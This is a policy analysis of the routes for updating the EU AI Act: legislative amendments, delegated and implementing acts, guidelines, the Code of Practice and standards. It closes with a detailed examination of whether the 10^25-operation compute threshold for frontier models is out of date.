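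The Council added a ban to its mandate on 13 March, and Parliament's committees backed one five days later. By 17 April the negotiators had agreed to cover both sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and to draft the ban narrowly so that it would not catch harmless systems. The news service Table.Media (2026) reported that some details were still in dispute at the end of the month, but the 7 May deal included them. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, 264 days after the Council added it to its mandate and about eleven months after the Grok scandal.

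The ban on nudification apps had several advantages that most proposals lack. A law amending the AI Act was already under negotiation and had to pass by August. Parliament and the Council both wanted the ban, and few companies were willing to defend the apps in public. The ban also fitted easily into Article 5, which already listed eight prohibited practices and came with fines and enforcement authorities. Companies could comply without waiting for harmonised standards or a notified body.

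The ban stretched the purpose of the amendment, which the Commission had presented as simplification. The European Parliament and Council argued in a recital that the ban would clarify companies' obligations and so help with "implementation challenges". This argument is a bit weak, but the Act already required the Commission to keep the list of prohibitions under review, so the subject was not new to the Act.

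The ban covers apps sold for making such images. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. These measures can include removing certain material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. If users get round them, the provider has to take reasonable corrective measures.

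For a company like the maker of Grok, this rule works as a safety duty on a general-purpose product. The provider may build a system that can produce the images, but it has to anticipate misuse, install effective safeguards and improve them when they fail. Rules against using a frontier model to design a biological weapon could take much the same form. Parliament and the Council agreed on the rule on images in less than two months of trilogues.

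### Could frontier rules travel the same way?

Lawmakers could add duties for language models through another legislative proposal, but it would need to be a suitable one. The 2026 amendment was suitable until July. The data proposal from the same package is a poor substitute because it amends different laws, and Parliament's rules don't allow amendments unrelated to the text before it. The reform of medical device law would change Annex I of the AI Act, but it would be hard to justify adding duties for language models to a law about medical devices.

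A better opportunity may come from the Commission's "digital fitness check", a review of how all the EU's digital laws work together. Niestadt describes it as the second step of the simplification programme, after the package of November 2025. The consultation for the review closed on 11 March 2026. If the review leads the Commission to propose amending the AI Act again, Parliament or the Council could try to add rules for frontier models to that proposal. Otherwise the Commission would have to propose those rules itself.

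Agreement on frontier models would be harder to reach than agreement on nudification apps, which cause a harm that almost everyone could picture and wanted to stop. Governments disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, and in 2023 three of the largest member states nearly blocked binding rules for them. A short, specific rule would have the best chance, such as a ban on releasing a model without safeguards against a named kind of misuse. A licensing system would be much harder to add late in a negotiation because the institutions would have to decide who grants the licences, on what evidence and with what staff. It would also be difficult to skip the impact assessment by calling such a change technical.

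A serious accident could change the politics quickly, as the Grok scandal did. But Parliament and the Council would then be writing rules on a difficult subject in a hurry, while thinking mainly about the latest incident.

People who want stricter rules for frontier models also have reason to be careful about asking for a new amendment, because once the Commission reopens the Act, others can use the opportunity to weaken it. Shortly before the 2025 proposal, civil society groups and trade unions called on the EU to halt "any attempts to reopen" the AI Act and several other digital laws. Their worry was reasonable, since Parliament later proposed deleting Section A, which the Commission hadn't asked for. An amendment meant to strengthen the duties in Chapter V could likewise end up weakening them.

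If the Commission nevertheless proposed new frontier rules on 1 January 2027, they would enter into force in early September 2027 at the speed of the 2026 amendment. At the average speed for laws concluded at first reading, the procedure would end around June 2028, and at the speed of the original Act, the rules would enter into force in April 2030. The September 2027 date would require something like the August deadline, which proposals to add duties don't normally have. The average is a more realistic guide, and companies would probably get some months after that to prepare.

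## What can the Commission update without a new law?

The Commission can amend several of the AI Act's annexes, and the compute threshold for frontier models, through delegated acts. It can settle procedures and some technical details through implementing acts. It also has softer tools, such as guidelines and the Code of Practice. On the whole, these powers and tools give it more control over which models and systems come under the strict rules than over what those rules require.

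### Delegated acts

The Commission drafts a delegated act after consulting experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as those experts and can send their own people to the meetings. The Commission also usually publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.

Once the Commission has adopted a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have the three to six months under Article 97 to object, but they can't amend the text. Under Article 290 of the EU Treaty, an objection needs an absolute majority of MEPs or a qualified majority of governments. If neither institution objects, the act takes effect, whereas an ordinary proposal needs the approval of both. The act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

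Most of the powers run for five years from 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and Council added two in 2026, which run from 27 July of that year. All renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the term ends. Either can also revoke a power at any time, though acts already in force stay valid.

A simple delegated act would probably take about eight months. Drafting, consultation and adoption would take about five of those months, and the objection period about three. A disputed act could easily take more than a year.

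### Implementing acts

An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law, such as the procedure for fining a company, but does not change the law's text. Article 98 sends drafts to a committee of member-state representatives, which the Commission chairs. If a qualified majority supports the draft, the Commission adopts it. If a qualified majority opposes it, the Commission has to change the draft or take it to an appeal committee. Without a qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually adopt the draft, but not if a simple majority of governments opposes it or if it concerns the protection of human health or safety. Parliament can tell the Commission that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but it cannot veto the draft.

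The Commission used this procedure in March 2025 to set up the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it on general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment also let the Commission use the procedure to set detailed rules for how the AI Office carries out its new supervision of AI systems. By 19 November, less than four months after the amendment took effect, the Commission had published a draft for comment. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, broadly supported the draft but recommended more protection for third parties who give the Commission information. At the pace of that draft, a procedural measure could realistically take about six months from start to finish, though one that imposed large costs on companies would probably take longer.

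### The limit in the Treaty

Article 290 reserves the "essential elements" of a law for Parliament and the Council. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a choice is essential if it requires lawmakers to make a political judgment between conflicting interests, or if it seriously interferes with fundamental rights. In 2012 the Court annulled Council rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders because they let border guards seize ships and detain people, and the Court held that only the legislature could grant such powers.

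The Court doesn't seem to have ruled on which parts of the AI Act are essential. A requirement to get a licence before training a frontier model would almost certainly count as essential, but the figure of 10^25 operations almost certainly doesn't, because the lawmakers who set it also gave the Commission the power to change it.

The Treaty also requires a law to define the content and scope of every power it delegates, and in practice the Commission will usually run into this limit first. It can therefore use only the powers delegated in the Act, which Article 97 lists. If a provision isn't on that list, the Commission can't amend it by delegated act, however minor the change.

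### What delegated acts can change

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, modify them or remove them. A new use has to fall within one of the annex's eight areas, such as education or employment, and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission could therefore add a new kind of software that schools use to make decisions about pupils, but not software for designing viruses, which none of the eight areas covers. It can remove a use only if it shows that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it won't reduce overall protection.

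The Commission can also change the conditions under which an Annex III system is exempt from high-risk status. A less well-known power, in Article 43(6), lets it require outside assessment for Annex III uses where providers currently assess their own systems. This could change the Act a great deal, but the Commission has to consider whether there are enough notified bodies, and at present there are too few.

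The European Commission's main power to update the rules for frontier models is in Article 51(3). Under that article, it must amend the computation threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to identify the most capable models, for example by adding a test of dangerous capabilities. The words "when necessary" leave the timing largely to the Commission.

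Under Article 52(4), the Commission can specify and update all the criteria in Annex XIII, which it uses to designate individual models as posing systemic risk. They include the model's size, its training data, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Under the one criterion with a numerical threshold, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

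The Commission can also update what makers of high-risk systems must document (Annex IV) and what providers of general-purpose models must document (Annexes XI and XII), and set methods for measuring the computation and energy a model uses. It could ask frontier developers to describe how they test models that act on their own for hours at a time. But that wouldn't require them to run any tests, and a company that ran none could arguably comply by saying so.

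In 2026, the Commission gained two narrower powers, which let it relax duties for products and update the codes for notified bodies. The codes currently put "Agentic AI" in a catch-all group of emerging technologies, and the Commission could give it a code of its own.

### What needs a new law

Article 97 doesn't give the Commission power to amend the definitions in Article 3, including those of an AI system, a general-purpose model and systemic risk. The 2021 proposal defined AI by a list of techniques in an annex, which the Commission could have updated by delegated act. Parliament and the Council replaced that list with a definition in Article 3.

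Changing the exemptions in Article 2, including those for military uses and scientific research, also requires a new law. Since July 2026, Article 2 has contained one delegated power, but only for relaxing duties for products. The Commission also can't add a law to Annex I or move one between Sections A and B. Parliament and the Council made the move for machinery.

Article 55 is the most important provision for frontier models that Article 97 doesn't let the Commission amend. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission can bring more models under these duties by changing the threshold, but it can't add another duty, such as getting approval before release. It also can't add to the bans in Article 5 or raise the fines.

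Lawmakers also kept control of the timetable by refusing to let a Commission decision trigger the high-risk rules, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Article 55's broad wording gives it some flexibility. Providers must evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art" and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Complying in 2028 may therefore require quite different measures than it did in 2025. But companies need to know what the state of the art is, and the Act leaves most of that detail to guidelines, codes and standards.

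### Guidelines

The Commission publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act. They don't bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. They still matter a lot for frontier models, because the Commission alone enforces the rules for these models and would find it hard to fine a company for following the guidelines.

Guidelines are also the closest the Commission can get to changing a definition. It has published guidelines on what counts as an AI system and on the prohibited practices. In July 2025 it added guidelines on which models and companies Chapter V covers, about three months after opening a consultation on them. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), the draft guidelines on high-risk systems deal with agentic systems, which the Act as adopted in 2024 doesn't mention.

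Updates that don't need a new law aren't always quick, as the missed deadline for the guidelines on high-risk systems shows. The Act's old wording, reproduced in *CHAPTER IX* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding template for companies' plans for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. That date passed while lawmakers were negotiating the amendment. They then replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The nineteen-month delay will probably do little harm, since the high-risk rules have been postponed too. But companies whose systems fall under Annex III will have only three months between the new deadline and the start of their duties.

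### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice explains the duties of model providers in much more detail than the Act does. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with four rounds of comments, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. The work took just under a year, from the AI Office's call for participants in July 2024 to publication on 10 July 2025. That was quick for a document of this kind, but the Code still came out more than two months after the legal deadline. Twenty-six companies signed at first, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

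Providers can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. This isn't conclusive proof, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. Providers that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply.

The Act sets no date for revising the Code. The amended provision, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate revisions "as appropriate". Under the Code, updates are expected at least every two years, so the first would be due by July 2027. A limited revision might take six months, because the structure and drafting procedure already exist.

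No government can veto a new version of the Code, but companies can refuse to sign it, which gives the largest developers some influence over the text. If the AI Office backed a much stricter Code and most of them refused to sign, the Commission would need a lot of staff to judge each company's own methods of complying separately.

The Commission can also influence how companies apply the existing Code. Under Commitment 8, companies must decide who inside the company is responsible for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that risk management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these terms using EU law and practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist and a list of priorities for companies. The study can't add to the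 Code, but companies that follow it will probably find it easier to answer the AI Office's questions.

Signatories also discuss individual measures with the AI Office in a taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the July meeting covered model safety, systemic risk management and copyright. The taskforce is probably the fastest way to clear up a practical problem, but it doesn't help with companies that haven't signed.

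### The lost power to make the Code binding

Until July 2026, the Commission may have been able to extend the Code to those companies. The old version of Article 56(6), available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed it to approve a code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". The Act didn't explain what that meant. On the strongest reading, the Code would have become the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that hadn't signed it, while on a weaker reading it would have remained one of several.

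The amendment deleted this power. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that the Commission should impose uniform conditions only where "strictly necessary". They considered formal approval unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption of conformity. They also deleted the equivalent power for codes on marking AI-generated content.

This reasoning is partly circular, because one reason the Code had limited legal effect was that the Commission hadn't used the power that might have given it more. The argument works for signatories, who can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. It is a weaker justification for the Commission losing the power over developers that don't sign, as Meta publicly refused to do in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign still has to obey Articles 53 and 55, but the Commission can't insist on the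 Code's methods and has to show that the developer's own are inadequate.

Under Article 56(9), the Commission may still adopt common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. These rules would bind every provider, but the Commission can't make an adequate code binding. The AI Office and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the current Code as adequate on 1 August 2025. Before the Commission could use Article 56(9), the AI Office would probably have to conclude that the Code had become inadequate, for instance because models had outgrown it.

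The amendment may make it slightly easier to approve a revised Code. The AI Office and the Board used to assess codes together. The Commission now assesses them itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

### Harmonised standards

Standards have a stronger legal effect than guidelines or the Code, because companies that follow them get a presumption of conformity, but they have taken much longer to produce. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

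The first standard came 41 months after the request. That figure is a little unfair, since Parliament and the Council were still writing the law for the first year, but even counting from the Act's entry into force, the standard took 26 months. If standards for frontier models took as long, they could describe safety tests for models that companies had already replaced several times.

The Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It presents the Code as a comparable tool for compliance, although following the Code doesn't give companies the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. One argument for waiting is that methods for testing frontier models are changing quickly, and a standard might lock in the wrong ones.

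Until the Commission requests a standard for frontier models, it also can't use Article 41 for them. That article allows it to write "common specifications" by implementing act if the standards bodies refuse a request or don't deliver. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as standards, and a company that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. For frontier models, this would come fairly close to making parts of the Code binding.

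### The scheduled reviews

Article 112 requires the Commission to check regularly whether the Act needs changing. Holistic AI's *Article 112* confirms that the 2026 amendment left it alone. The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives these dates:

| Deadline | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|
| Every year | The uses in Annex III and the list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether Annex III needs new areas; the transparency rules; supervision; progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models |
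| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for AI that isn't high-risk |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs an AI agency |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

None of these reviews is specifically about the safety duties of frontier developers. The annual review covers two lists that don't include those duties. The review of the AI Office may assess how well the Office supervises models, but the first review certain to cover all of Chapter V is due in August 2029, four years after the chapter began to apply.

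If the Commission attached a proposal to that report, and the proposal took the average time for a law agreed at first reading, the procedure would end in early 2031. The Commission could act sooner, because Article 112(10) requires it to propose amendments "if necessary", taking account of developments in technology, and sets no date.

### What the Commission chose to do first

Many of the Commission's powers to adopt secondary rules have no deadline, so the order in which it uses them depends on its staff and priorities. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal list from early February 2026 that the news service MLex saw. The top priority was an implementing act on how the Commission would enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including procedural safeguards and fines. Other priorities included regulatory sandboxes,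 the AI Office's role and a review of the compute threshold.

The Commission gave lower priority to energy reporting, codes of practice and the criteria for systemic risk. It was unclear whether it would still adopt those measures in 2026. The item on codes may have referred to the Commission's power to approve them by implementing act. Lawmakers deleted that power five months later.

Putting enforcement first made sense, because the Commission's power to fine model providers was due to start that August and companies could challenge fines if the procedure was unclear. Postponing the criteria for systemic risk is harder to defend, because the Commission will have to rely on them more if the amount of training computation becomes a poor guide to what a model can do.

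### The tools compared

The times below are estimates for a fairly uncontroversial measure, starting when the Commission begins work.

| Tool | What it can change | Who can block it | Shortest realistic time | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Annex III uses; compute threshold and benchmarks; Annex XIII criteria; documentation lists | Parliament or Council | About 8 months | Apparently none; the July 2026 text still has the original threshold |
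| Implementing act | Enforcement procedures; common specifications; common rules if a code is inadequate | Member states in committee | About 6 months | Scientific panel set up in 2025; draft procedures for supervising AI systems in November 2026 |
| Guidelines | The Commission's interpretation of the Act | Nobody in advance; the Court of Justice can reject the interpretation | About 3 months | Bans, definition of AI and scope of Chapter V; drafts on high-risk systems |
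| Revised Code of Practice | Detailed measures for model providers | No formal veto, but providers can refuse to sign | About 6 months | First Code in July 2025; apparently no revision |
| Harmonised standard | Technical detail, with a presumption of conformity | Standards bodies, by not agreeing; the Commission, by not referencing it | More than 2 years | One for high-risk AI; none requested for general-purpose models |

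## Which frontier models does the Act cover, and is its compute threshold out of date?

Chapter V of the AI Act applies to every general-purpose model that a company supplies in the EU, but its safety duties apply only to the makers of models with systemic risk. In practice, a model is put in that category when its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Negotiators chose the figure in 2023, and more than thirty models now exceed it. The Commission can change it by delegated act, so the threshold is a good test of whether the faster ways of updating the Act work.

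### What counts as a general-purpose model

The definition in Article 3 depends on how many different tasks a model can do well, and it sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations.

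The threshold of 10^23 operations has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 operations isn't general-purpose if it was trained only to transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather. A model below 10^23 can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

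Companies often build on someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original did. Most fine-tuning uses far less.

When a company updates its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the first stage in which it learns from a huge amount of data, and includes everything the company does to it afterwards. Companies whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply, and the Commission applies this grace period to the model's whole life. A company that keeps upgrading an old model without a new pre-training run could therefore argue that it need not bring even its 2026 version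 into compliance until August 2027.

### How a model gets the systemic-risk label

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

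A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will do so. Developers reserve their chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. The Commission may therefore learn about a model months before anyone can use it. The company must report the compute figure to two significant digits and explain how it calculated it.

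The company can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The European Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. For example, if a model could help somebody build a weapon, training it to refuse is a way to meet the safety duties but doesn't exempt the company from them. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only if it agrees.

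Designation is meant for models that the threshold misses. The Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, whose 60 experts it appointed on 1 June 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue an alert by simple majority, but the Commission decides whether to designate the model. A designated company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission doesn't seem to have designated any model so far.

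### The arithmetic

A common formula for the computation used in training is:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

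For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Training it would take about 35 days on ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. If the model used all 671 billion parameters for every token, the formula would give about 6 × 10^25.

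The formula covers only the basic training. The European Commission also wants companies to count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, meaning training examples produced by a model. A developer that generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

Companies may choose their own estimation method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A company whose honest estimate is 8 × 10^24 therefore doesn't have to notify, although the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25. The margin is wide for a legal threshold, but it matters only for models close to that threshold.

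### What providers have to do

Articles 53 and 55 contain the main duties. The Code of Practice covers most of them in more detail, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

| Duty in the Act | Which models | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | All, with an open-source exemption | A standard form covering design, data, computation and energy use |
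| Inform companies that build on the model | All, with an open-source exemption | The same form shows what these companies should receive |
| Have a copyright policy | All | Respect for website owners' opt-outs; a contact point for complaints |
| Publish a summary of the training data | All | Nothing; the Commission has its own template |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Systemic risk only | Standards for testing; outside evaluators in most cases |
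| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk only | A written safety framework and a report on each model |
| Report serious incidents | Systemic risk only | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure | Systemic risk only | Security measures against thieves, including insiders |

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there unless they qualify for that exemption.

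Under the Code, companies must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can break into hospital networks without human help. The developer must already have decided, in its safety framework, what level of ability it considers too dangerous. It compares the test results with that level, adds safeguards and tests again. It may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it must send the AI Office a report explaining why.

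The safety framework must also describe how the company divides responsibility for systemic risk. According to the European Commission, Measure 8.2 says the company must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

This approach is weak because the developer sets the danger level, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. In November 2026 three think tanks, two MEPs and several researchers wrote in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including how much computation a company had used (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The computation figure matters for the threshold too, because a company that understates it may never come to the AI Office's attention.

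### What the Commission can do to enforce the duties

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers over model providers:

- It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code (Article 92).
- It can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93).
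- It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could have to pay up to €1.2 billion. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is enough for a fine. A company therefore can't safely hide a breach by staying silent. For a large developer, losing access to the EU market could cost more than the fine.

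The AI Office intends to use these formal powers when talking to developers isn't enough. It has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* summarises an article by Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, who argues that the order in which the Office uses its powers will affect how seriously companies take it.

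Companies that sign the Code face easier enforcement. The Commission will mainly check whether they follow it, and may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. It expects other companies to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. Those companies may also get more requests for information and access to their models.

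The first public test came in the autumn, when the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents involving their models. The Commission doesn't seem to have fined any company under Chapter V yet.

### Where the threshold came from and how many models exceed it

In 2023, the negotiators wanted a simple way to pick out the few models at the frontier. When they reached their deal that December, the Commission said the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. Two months before the deal, a US executive order, since revoked, had set a higher threshold, requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

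The class is much larger now. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a second-hand report, says that Epoch AI's count had passed 30 by May 2026. Another Tech Jacks Solutions report, on Epoch AI's April data, gives only 12 "notable" models, but the two figures probably count different things, since "notable" is a narrower category in Epoch AI's database. The higher figure is more plausible because Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models by mid-2025, and it is probably too low for December 2026.

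All these counts are partly guesswork, because developers rarely publish the figures needed for the calculation. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Such a list would largely settle the count, but none seems to be public.

An increase in the number of models above the compute threshold doesn't by itself show that the threshold is wrong. If thirty models can now do what only GPT-4 could do in 2023, perhaps all thirty should be subject to safety duties. But the Act covers models that match the most advanced ones, and the European Commission says this doesn't mean a fixed level of ability. A model that only equals GPT-4 is far behind the frontier in 2026, so its maker would have a good argument that the Act shouldn't cover it.

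Companies with older or weaker models can ask to leave the class, so the threshold is not completely rigid. But the Act treats such cases as exceptions. If a large share of the models above the threshold could leave on request, the presumption would be a poor guide to which models belong in the class, and the AI Office would have to spend its time processing requests about models that raise little concern.

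### What the threshold misses

Some models below the threshold may be more dangerous than many above it, partly because of distillation. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its answers to train a smaller "student", which can pick up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate the answers toward the student's total, unless the answers are publicly accessible, but does not count the computation used to train the teacher. Suppose training the teacher took 10^26 operations, and generating the answers and training the student together took 5 × 10^24. The student falls below the threshold even if it performs nearly as well as the teacher.

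DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how easily this can be done. It trained much smaller models from other companies on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1. The small models became far better at mathematics and programming.

A different problem is that an operation spent on reinforcement learning can add more ability than one spent on pre-training, but the threshold counts them equally. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and learns from whether it succeeded. This computation counts towards the threshold, except for what goes into training separate models that grade the attempts.

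DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, mostly with reinforcement learning. By its own figures, training V3 cost about $5.6 million in chip time, and the further training cost $294,000, roughly 5% as much. R1 came close to OpenAI's best released reasoning model at the time, yet these figures put its training compute well below the 10^25 threshold. If another company had done the same to V3, whose parameters anyone can download, it would probably not even have become a provider, because 5% is far below the one-third threshold for modified models.

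The threshold also leaves out computation at the time of use, because it counts only training. Many current models work through a problem at length before answering, and they tend to do better with more time. A user can also run many copies of a model at once and keep the best result. This extra computation doesn't help decide which models enter the class, but it matters once they are in it, because the Code requires companies to test models under conditions that bring out their full abilities.

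A model trained with less compute than the threshold still has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models. Article 51 then classes it as a model with systemic risk, and its maker owes the safety duties. But according to the European Commission, only crossing the compute threshold currently triggers the duty to notify. The maker could therefore be bound by the strictest rules in Chapter V without having to tell the Commission about the model. Unless the maker comes forward, the Commission or the scientific panel has to notice the model and assess it.

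### The case for counting computation

Despite these faults, the threshold has advantages that are hard to replace. The figure is fairly easy to estimate, and a company knows it before training starts, whereas capabilities can be tested only once the model exists. Computation is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, because a developer can train a model to do well on a test or, if a high score brings extra duties, to do badly.

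Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended computation thresholds on largely these grounds in a 2024 paper, *Training Compute Thresholds*. They recommended using a threshold as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding which safeguards a company should adopt. Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published the same year. She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number is likely to select the wrong models.

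They disagree less than it seems. DeepSeek's models support Hooker's claim that a fixed compute threshold will miss some dangerous models, but that matters less if the threshold is only a first filter and the regulator has a good way of finding the rest. In the EU, the presumption is supposed to be that filter, and the Commission is supposed to find the remaining models through designation. The presumption applies automatically, but the Commission needs staff and criteria to designate models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people in October.

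### Should the threshold go up or down?

Article 51(3) gives two reasons for updating the threshold, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but they would require opposite changes. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more models exceed the threshold, and it has to rise if it is to cover only the leading ones. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so the threshold has to fall if it is to keep covering models that are equally dangerous.

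By a rough calculation, the two aims now imply thresholds that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used for the largest models was growing four to five times a year. At four times a year, a threshold that kept its 2023 position relative to the leaders would have risen 64-fold in three years, from 10^25 operations to about 6 × 10^26. Also in 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10^25 operations in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 now. Growth may have slowed since these estimates, and the second has a wide margin of error.

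The Act's definition supports raising the threshold, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. But if a 2024 model could help an amateur make a pathogen, it still can in 2026, even though better models exist. The older model adds little danger only if the better ones lack good safeguards, so that an attacker would use those instead. If companies protect their newest models well, attackers have a reason to turn to older ones, especially those they can download and run without supervision.

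### The options and who can choose them

| Option | Who can do it | What would change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 | The Commission, by doing nothing | More models enter the class each year | Staff time goes to models behind the frontier |
| Raise it, for example to 10^26 | The Commission, by delegated act | Fewer companies have safety duties | Fairly capable models lose their safeguards |
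| Add capability tests | The Commission, by delegated act | Tests help to identify the most capable models at any size | Tests date quickly, and companies can game them |
| Count more of the computation, such as a teacher's training | The Commission, by revising its guidelines | Some distilled models cross the line | Hard to calculate when the teacher belongs to another company |
| Designate single models | The Commission, alone or after an alert from the panel | One model at a time enters the class | Slow and labour-intensive |
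| Replace the definition of high-impact capabilities | Parliament and the Council, by a new law | The class could depend on a fixed level of danger | Would probably take years |

Raising the compute threshold would be the easiest change to explain. It would help smaller developers and let the AI Office concentrate on the few companies at the frontier. But it would not address distilled models. Open-source models between the old and new thresholds would also no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, so their makers could shed the safety duties and regain the exemption from documentation duties.

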